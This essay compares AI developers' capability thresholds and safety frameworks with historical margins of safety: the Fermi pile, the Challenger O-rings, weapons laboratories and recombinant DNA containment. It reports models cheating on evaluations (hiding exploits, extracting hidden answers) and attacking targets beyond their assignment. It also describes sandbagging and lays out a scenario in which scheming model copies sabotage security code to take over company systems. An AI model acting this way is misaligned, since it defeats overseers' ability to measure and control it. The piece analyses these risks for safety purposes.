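Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The straight-line forecasts all predict criticality too early, which is the safe direction for an error, and they become more accurate as the pile approaches it. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls a plain graph of the rising neutron activity "more direct and dramatic" but less useful.

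Well before they reached the critical layer, the builders slid strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, into slots in the pile. They removed the strips once a day to take a reading. Any one strip could keep even the finished pile below criticality.

### The last few feet

On the evening of 1 December, the night crew laid the last layer. Two of the group's leaders, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, took measurements and were certain that the pile would run if they withdrew the control rods. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods in place.

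The next morning the group had three sets of rods. A motor would drive the first in automatically if the neutron intensity passed a set limit. Weights would pull in the second if a physicist, who stood ready with an axe, cut the rope holding it out. George Weil moved the third by hand. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull his rod out to the 13-foot mark. The counters sped up, and Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the line would level off, which it did. Below criticality the neutron count settles at a fixed level, so each levelling-off confirmed that *k* was still less than 1. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, and Fermi predicted the result each time. At 11:35 the automatic rod slammed in because somebody had set its limit too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

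In the middle of the afternoon, Fermi had Weil pull the rod out one more foot and correctly predicted that this time the line recording neutron intensity would keep climbing. The pile ran for 28 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and reached about half a watt. Ten days later the group ran it at 200 watts. They went no higher, to keep radiation outside the building well below the accepted limit.

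### Why there was time to react

More than 99% of the neutrons from fission appear at once, and in a graphite pile each takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. The rest, about 0.65% for uranium-235, appear when fragments of the split atoms decay, seconds or even a minute later.

With every strip out, Fermi's pile had a *k* of about 1.0006. If all its neutrons had been prompt, their number would have grown by 0.06% every thousandth of a second and doubled in just over a second. But the excess of 0.0006 was less than a tenth of the fraction of neutrons that were delayed, 0.0065, so the prompt neutrons could not sustain the chain reaction alone. Its growth depended on the delayed ones, and Fermi measured a doubling time of about a minute. He found it "rather easy" to hold the power steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then.

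The delay would have vanished if *k* had risen above roughly 1.0065, the point of prompt criticality, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Fermi's group could therefore cross the first threshold safely as long as they stayed far below the second.

Louis Slotin, whom the U.S. Department of Energy lists among those in the squash court, accidentally crossed the second threshold at Los Alamos on 21 May 1946. He was lowering a hollow beryllium shell over a ball of plutonium. The beryllium reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so *k* rose as the gap closed. Slotin was holding the gap open with a screwdriver instead of the usual spacers. The screwdriver slipped, the shell dropped into place, and there was a flash of blue light. He threw the shell off at once, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died nine days later. Alvin Graves, one of the three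 men who had stood over Fermi's pile with the cadmium solution, was standing close behind Slotin and survived.

Slotin had a neutron counter running and understood the theory as well as anyone in the room. But a slip of the hand could move the shell much further than the distance left before the assembly went critical, and there was no safety rod to drop. Plutonium has about a third of uranium's share of delayed neutrons, and neutron generations follow each other far faster in a compact metal ball than in graphite, so nobody could have reacted in time. Los Alamos stopped doing this work by hand and ran later experiments by remote control.

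### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers have borrowed the idea of approaching danger in stages. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Most large developers now publish a framework for doing this. *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, an essay about the first such frameworks, finds that they share a basic plan, in which the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or bioengineering, before releasing it and adds protections if those abilities exceed a preset level.

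Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, has four thresholds.

| Danger | What counts as crossing | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as now |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
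| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on the model heavily, and it has enough access and ability that sabotage is plausible | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research | The model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of AI | Log and analyse all critical development work, and get outside review of its reports |

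For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that catastrophe will not follow, but it does not promise to meet that standard if others do not.

Anthropic originally aimed to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. Since February 2026 it has planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to publish a further discussion whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

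### OpenAI's path from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model was High in cybersecurity if it removed bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI required safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones.

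On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution.

Six months later, on 7 August, Reuters (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

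The threshold was only one reason for these pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI was tightening its controls in response.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. The release began two days later. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), describes a release that starts with selected organisations and extends within days to paying ChatGPT users, whose version refuses advanced hacking requests.

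OpenAI therefore went from High to Critical in just under seven months. In response to reaching Critical, its highest level, the company delayed some work for weeks and allowed some users to do more than others, but it still released the model.

The first version of OpenAI's framework set a different condition for Critical models. OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions, according to *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*. The essay's criticism was that nobody knew what evidence would count. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show why the condition was worth having. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, a pre-release version of the model attacked targets outside its assignment without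 being asked, by tampering with software the targets relied on. OpenAI's cyber filters were off for these tests, so the results do not show what ordinary users could get the model to do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

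Anthropic stopped promising this unconditionally on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

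Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with careless rivals.

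Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise to pause even if competitors did not, and that this was Anthropic's fault. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it drop them openly than break them.

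Anthropic may be right that pausing while others continue would make the world less safe, but a staged approach relies on someone being willing to stop when a measurement reaches a preset limit. Anthropic will now stop only if its competitors are far behind or equally careful.

Later revisions have not restored the promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and the July version still does not commit the company to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap proposes a separate policy on how fast AI development should go.

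In late November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company described the six-week postponement as a precaution rather than a response to any particular danger.

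### A gauge with no known zero

Fermi's measurement was useful because it changed long before the reactor reached the threshold, he knew which value marked the threshold, and he had a theory of what would happen beyond it. No measure of AI ability has all three of these advantages.

Anthropic tried to build something similar. Under its first policy, its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" short of the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that current techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought this posed little risk as long as abilities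 improved smoothly, but warned that it might eventually need numerical predictions.

Anthropic's policy has since moved further from fixed measurements. The 2024 version replaced tests chosen in advance with an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. There are good reasons for this, since a fixed test can miss a new danger, but Fermi could say in advance where the line on the graph would stop.

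Fermi's forecasts also became more accurate as the pile grew. In contrast, when Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, it reported that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

Part of the trouble is that nobody knows where the equivalent of a reactor's critical point lies for AI. Imagine that successive models score 40%, 55% and 65% on a test of laboratory skills. A forecaster can extend the line, but has no theory for working out the score at which a model would enable a small team to build a weapon. People also choose the thresholds and sometimes reword them. Between February and July, Anthropic changed its second weapons threshold from significant help for a team to replacing a rare specialist, which sounds harder to reach. It also lowered the required harm from far worse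 than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Both changes may be improvements, but they make it difficult to plot progress towards the threshold.

The threshold for automated research can at least refer to something observable, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. However, developers may only be sure of the doubling after it has happened. Anthropic tries to allow for this by also counting a doubling that it expects.

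### Large steps and slow brakes

Fermi built the reactor one layer at a time, then moved a control rod feet or inches at a time. An AI developer usually learns what a new model can do only after training it, when the whole step has been taken. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Astra went outside its assignment more than four times as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 6.3% of runs. One test can't measure every difference between two models, but this result shows that the change from one model to the next can be large.

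Developers could take smaller steps by testing partly trained models, or by increasing computing power more gradually from one model to the next. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also set a time limit. Whether fourfold is a small step depends on how close the threshold is. Fermi's count, for example, nearly tripled as the pile grew from 51 layers to 54.

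Anthropic has tried to add a delay to AI development, which has no natural equivalent of delayed neutrons. Scripps News reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, a process that resembles a chain reaction. A wait between generations is a sensible way to slow that process, but this one is short. If a generation takes four months, two weeks lengthens it by about an eighth, whereas delayed neutrons made Fermi's pile roughly fifty times slower.

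Fermi's group could also pause work on the pile with almost no disadvantage. They believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and the government was already negotiating with DuPont over a $350 million plant based on their unproved design. They could still lock the rods overnight or stop for lunch, because a delay of a few hours gave nobody else an advantage.

AI developers lose more by stopping, although they sometimes do stop. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced its "costly delays" within days of its stock market debut. Competition evidently allows pauses of several weeks. Nobody has tried an indefinite pause, which a developer would need if its model crossed a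 capability threshold and it could not find a safeguard that worked.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic makes this harder by racing towards superintelligence in order to set an example, since its racing encourages others to race too. Anthropic's answer is that responsible developers have most influence at the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The second possibility matters because a rule that binds every developer would remove the main reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop alone.

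### The danger before release

A check just before release can also come too late. *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* makes this objection to the early frameworks. Developers first use new models internally, often to write code for the next ones, which gives the models access to computing power and model weights. A scheming AI, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could exploit that access before release.

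In the essay's example of how this might happen, a model working as a programmer adds a subtle flaw to security software. A second copy reviews the code and avoids writing the test that would expose the flaw, and a third uses the flaw to take control of the company's computers. The model can then alter what the staff see. None of this requires the model to invent a weapon, so a developer looking only for abilities that outsiders could misuse might miss this danger.

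Anthropic's early policy covered internal use, but the essay argues that its safeguards were not designed to stop an escape. The newer thresholds partly address this objection. Anthropic now has a threshold for sabotage by its own models, and OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra almost four weeks before releasing it. In November, Amodei called for stronger risk assessment requirements that would cover models AI companies use only internally.

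The timing is still a weakness. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must discuss a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days of deciding that it is using one. A model could therefore have access to the company's code for a month before Anthropic had to publish its analysis, whereas Fermi's group took readings while they were still building the pile.

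## The Challenger seals and the safety margins in AI evaluations

A developer that means to stop before a dangerous threshold has to decide how far before it to stop. Engineers in older fields deal with this by leaving a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the load a structure should have to bear and the load that would break it. They usually express it as a safety factor:

safety factor = capacity / expected load

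A rope that breaks at 300 kilograms and is meant to carry 100 has a safety factor of three. The extra strength allows for what the engineers failed to foresee, such as a heavier load, a bad batch of fibre or a mistake in their calculations.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the safety factor for the structure of large aircraft at 1.5. Engineers work out the limit load, the heaviest they expect in service, and design the structure to survive 1.5 times that load. They must also check their load estimates against measurements in flight, unless they can show that their methods are reliable. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* describes the companion rule, which requires manufacturers to prove a structure's strength by testing it, with some exceptions.

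In January 1995 Boeing fixed a complete 777 airframe in a rig and pulled its wings upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times the limit load. That was just under 3% above the required 1.5. The margin was deliberately small because extra strength adds weight, but it was trustworthy because Boeing had a checked estimate of the load and a measured breaking point for the real structure, both in the same unit. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin applies to only one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure. The 777 test therefore didn't show whether the wings would crack as they aged.

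### The O-rings and the "safety factor of three"

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against the hot gas inside. The rings were supposed to stay intact, but after several flights engineers found that gas had eaten into the rubber or blown past it. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, management never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved. On 28 January 1986, in colder weather than at any earlier launch, a joint on one of Challenger's boosters leaked. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

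When officials considered whether that flight was safe, they looked at an earlier one on which gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, researchers had needed to cut a ring three times as deep, to one full radius, before it failed. The officials concluded that the seals had a safety factor of three.

The physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F of the commission's report. He compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but that does not mean it had a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that "there was no safety factor at all", because the bridge was designed to carry that load without cracking.

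The officials had divided fatal damage by observed damage. A true safety factor compares the load that causes damage with the load engineers expect, and the shuttle's engineers expected no erosion. Any erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way its designers didn't understand, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

NASA did have a mathematical model of the erosion. It assumed that the depth varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, an exponent chosen to best fit data on a similar material. Feynman pointed out that some of those data points lay at twice the value on the fitted curve, so from scatter alone, erosion predicted to reach a third of the radius could reach two thirds, leaving a safety factor of 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the putty that protected the ring. Gas also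 sometimes blew past a ring it had not eaten through, so a ring could fail with less than a full radius of erosion.

Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines, where the standard weakened more gradually. The original rule was that two sample engines should each run for twice the certified time without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, including the turbine blades of a fuel pump. The first cracks in those blades appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Officials argued that this was cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

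Finally, officials stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that they might be right, since a crack may grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it in time, but he objected that nobody had shown this. By then NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

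### How weapons laboratories compare margin with uncertainty

The officials responsible for the O-rings had a safety margin but did not know how much of it their uncertainty used up. American nuclear weapons laboratories have had to quantify this for their weapons since they stopped explosive testing. Hruby (2022) says in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider* that the last US explosive test, on 23 September 1992, was the 1,054th, and that few people at the time thought the pause would last. President Trump suggested in late 2025 that testing might restart, though the Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell what policy change, if any, would follow.

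Every year the directors of the three laboratories must still tell the government whether the weapons are safe and would work. Since 2001 they have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The staff list the steps at which a weapon could fail, then estimate a margin, *M*, and a total uncertainty, *U*, for each step. The key figure is the ratio *M*/*U*.

The National Academies give the example of a detonator. Experiments show that it needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, so engineers design a circuit that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10.

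*M* = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

*U* = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

*M*/*U* = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

Even if both errors go the wrong way, the detonator gets 140 volts and needs 105. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty, *M*/*U*, were close to 1, the uncertainty could cancel the whole margin. A rough version of the same calculation works for the O-rings. Their margin was two thirds of a radius, and the scatter in the erosion formula alone gave an uncertainty of one third of a radius, so *M*/*U* was at most 2, without counting the uncertainty from the putty, the blow-by or the weather.

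A ratio of 3 can be excellent or poor, depending on what *U* means. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for the JASON group of scientific advisers. In terms of the detonator example, they say that any ratio above 1 is enough if *U* is an absolute limit on the error. If *U* is the standard deviation of a bell curve, a ratio of 3 gives better than 99.8% assurance. The ratio must be far larger if the distribution has a long tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. For the Lorentzian, a long-tailed distribution they mention, a ratio of 3 leaves about a 10% chance of failure (taking *U* as the half-width of the curve at half its height). It would take a ratio of more than 200 to match the assurance that a ratio of 3 gives on a bell curve. They write that a long tail is what people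 ordinarily mean by the chance that something is "broken".

They also wanted an allowance for the experts being wrong, and suggested counting how many past tests had surprised the people who planned them. They guessed that about 24 had, or roughly 2% of all tests, based on informal conversations with laboratory staff. The figure is rough because nobody had gone through the records, but few fields could produce even a rough estimate.

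The whole method depends on old tests. The laboratories estimate most margins with computer programs, which they adjust to match selected test results from before 1992. They still carry out small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and Exchange Monitor reports that they compare those results with the old test data too. Designers rarely tested a weapon at the point where it would only just work, which is where the method most needs data, so they have to rely heavily on calculation to locate the failure thresholds. Eardley and colleagues thought the data too limited for confident statistical analysis, and said that more explosive tests would not solve this.

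The laboratories therefore try to stay close to designs they have tested. When they planned a replacement warhead in the 2000s, they started from tested designs and raised the energy of the first stage to widen the margin. The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and asked them to find ways to measure closeness. Congress declined to fund the warhead for 2008.

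### Warning levels and the elicitation gap

In AI, a model's ability corresponds to the load on a structure, and the capability threshold corresponds to the breaking point. A developer that wants a margin can set a warning level below the threshold and respond when a model reaches it. Anthropic's early sixfold buffer in effective compute worked like this, but effective compute measures training effort, not ability. More training effort usually makes a model more capable, but a sixfold buffer doesn't show how far the model's ability is below the threshold.

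The margin between warning and danger also has to cover the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that connects it to tools and feeds the results back. A better scaffold can suddenly make the same model more capable, and users may find one months after release. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

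METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, tried to allow for this when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks that take people from seconds to many hours and fits a curve to its success rate. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes.

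METR then looked for reasons the figure might be too low. It tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the estimate fell below an hour, so testing the model only in that scaffold would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly three. METR also gave the model its largest computing budget yet, but beyond a certain point this helped only modestly. OpenAI told METR that it had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance, but METR did not verify this. These checks can only measure the gap between one method and the best that somebody has tried.

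To add a safety margin, METR extended the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead, used a value near the top of the plausible range, and assumed that the company might already have had equally capable models for 60 days. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR adopted 20 hours as its upper bound and judged that even a model at that level would probably be unable to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down. It based this judgement partly on seeing agents do worse at messy real work than on software tests. METR could not say how far above 20 hours the breaking point was.

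Cheating made little difference on that occasion. METR found 14 runs out of 385 in which the model had gamed the task, and counted them as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. With seven faulty tasks also removed, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, and its upper limit of 17.4 hours was still below 20 hours.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

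Seven months later, the same question of scoring made METR's measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its usual scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

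METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

Suppose a developer had decided that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours. (The number is invented, and no developer uses it.)

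| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Margin below 40 hours | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 28.7 hours | 3.5 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | −31 hours | 0.56 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — | Below −230 hours | Under 0.15 |

Each row shows a different scoring of the same model. On the first scoring, the developer could claim a safety factor of 3.5, higher than the one NASA claimed for its O-rings, but on the other two, the model passed the threshold some time ago.

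The 3.5 is also uncertain, because the top of the estimate's interval is 40 hours, exactly the invented threshold. The uncertainty on the dangerous side is therefore 28.7 hours, the same as the margin, so *M*/*U* is 1. This doesn't yet allow for doubt about the threshold or the choice of scoring.

None of the scorings is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with days of work when it may have copied the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to the equivalent of more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

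The best choice probably depends on the danger. If a developer is worried that a model could replace its researchers, a stolen answer is poor evidence that the model can do their work. Stolen answers should matter much more to a developer worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions, because they are examples of that ability, although the number of hours would still be the wrong measure of it.

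METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This conclusion is reasonable and quite possibly correct, but it is an expert judgement about how capable the model is, without the measured margin that existed the previous November.

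### What a margin needs

Boeing could trust its safety margin because it had a unit of measurement, a known failure point and an upper bound on the load. The shuttle officials measured O-ring damage by the depth of erosion, and the cutting experiment gave them a failure point for one way the rings could fail. But they had no upper bound on the load, and that alone made their safety factor of three worthless.

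AI evaluations are weaker on all of these. The time horizon is the closest thing to a common unit, but it is measured mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects a single model's horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured in software can't be applied to laboratory biology. No one has observed the failure point either. Weapons designers had records of where at least some devices had fizzled, but AI developers have no record of models that proved just capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The failure point may also move, since a model that could take down a power grid this year might fail against better defences next year.

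The load is perhaps the easiest of these problems to address. Evaluators can close loopholes in their tasks, write more long ones and try harder to elicit what a model can do. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so some of the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol may be fixable. These changes would shrink *U*, but evaluators would still need a threshold from which to measure *M*.

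### Precautionary classification

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to know the margin to act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

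OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later used the same reasoning to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

Both companies could do this without a unit or a failure point. Each only had to admit that it could not show its model was safe, and then act as if the model were unsafe. With the O-rings, officials did the opposite and treated a warning they couldn't explain as a reason for confidence. The companies' approach is closer to what the Atomic Energy Commission did after Semiscale, when it made designers assume that much of the emergency water would be lost. If the filters turn out to have been unnecessary, they will mainly have used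 some computing power and left some biologists' legitimate questions unanswered.

I would be wrong to treat this as a full substitute for a margin, though.

 

Precaution determines when to add safeguards, but not how strong they have to be. It works best while the next set of safeguards is ready and fairly cheap. If a developer has none to add, being cautious means pausing indefinitely, which nobody has yet tried.

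A cautious label also has to change what people do. In 1982 NASA put the booster joint in its most serious category, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in 1985 it made the seal problem a formal constraint on launches. Managers then waived the constraint for one flight after another, including Challenger's last.

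## Recombinant DNA containment and AI agents that left their test environments

A developer that can't measure its safety margin can still limit how far a failure spreads by putting a barrier around the hazard. Biologists relied on this kind of containment in the 1970s, when nobody could yet assess the dangers of recombinant DNA, and AI developers rely on it whenever they test how well a model can hack.

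### Eleven scientists ask for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, because nobody knew whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes could spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published an easy way to join DNA from different sources and grow the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria, so many laboratories could now attempt experiments like Berg's.

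In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria would copy. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential and had not been demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. It helped that the pause covered only part of the field and that the letter called for an international meeting, so nobody had to wait indefinitely.

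About 140 people, mostly biologists, attended that meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers built containment into the design of each experiment and matched it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pushed for using a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a second barrier in addition to the laboratory walls.

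### Strong walls and weak bacteria

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the recombinant DNA research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set one scale of containment for the laboratory and another for the bacterium.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An open bench and ordinary good practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of spray |
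| P3 | Controlled entry, and air pressure that kept air flowing inwards |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory with airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since 1922 |
| EK2 | A weakened strain whose cloned DNA had no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people |

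A researcher cloning random pieces of mouse DNA needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 bacterium. Primate DNA seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect humans, so it required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Researchers could make up for a less weakened bacterium by using a more secure laboratory, but the riskiest permitted work required high levels of both physical and biological containment.

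A rough calculation shows why. A litre of dense culture contains about 10¹² bacteria. If somebody spilled all of it outside, a survival rate of 1 in 10⁸ would leave 10,000 living cells. Suppose the laboratory also let only one bacterium in a million escape, a figure invented for this example. The expected number of survivors would then be 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 0.01. The two rates can be multiplied only if whatever causes one barrier to fail does not also weaken the other.

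Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the best-known weakened strain and named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. The bacterium could not make an essential part of its cell wall, so it should have burst without a special nutrient. But some early versions survived by coating themselves in a sticky substance, so Curtiss's group had to remove that ability too.

Researchers also broke the rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again. The carrier turned out to be safe, but the episode showed that the barriers depended on researchers being willing to wait for certification even when they were competing to be first.

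### Testing the feared experiment

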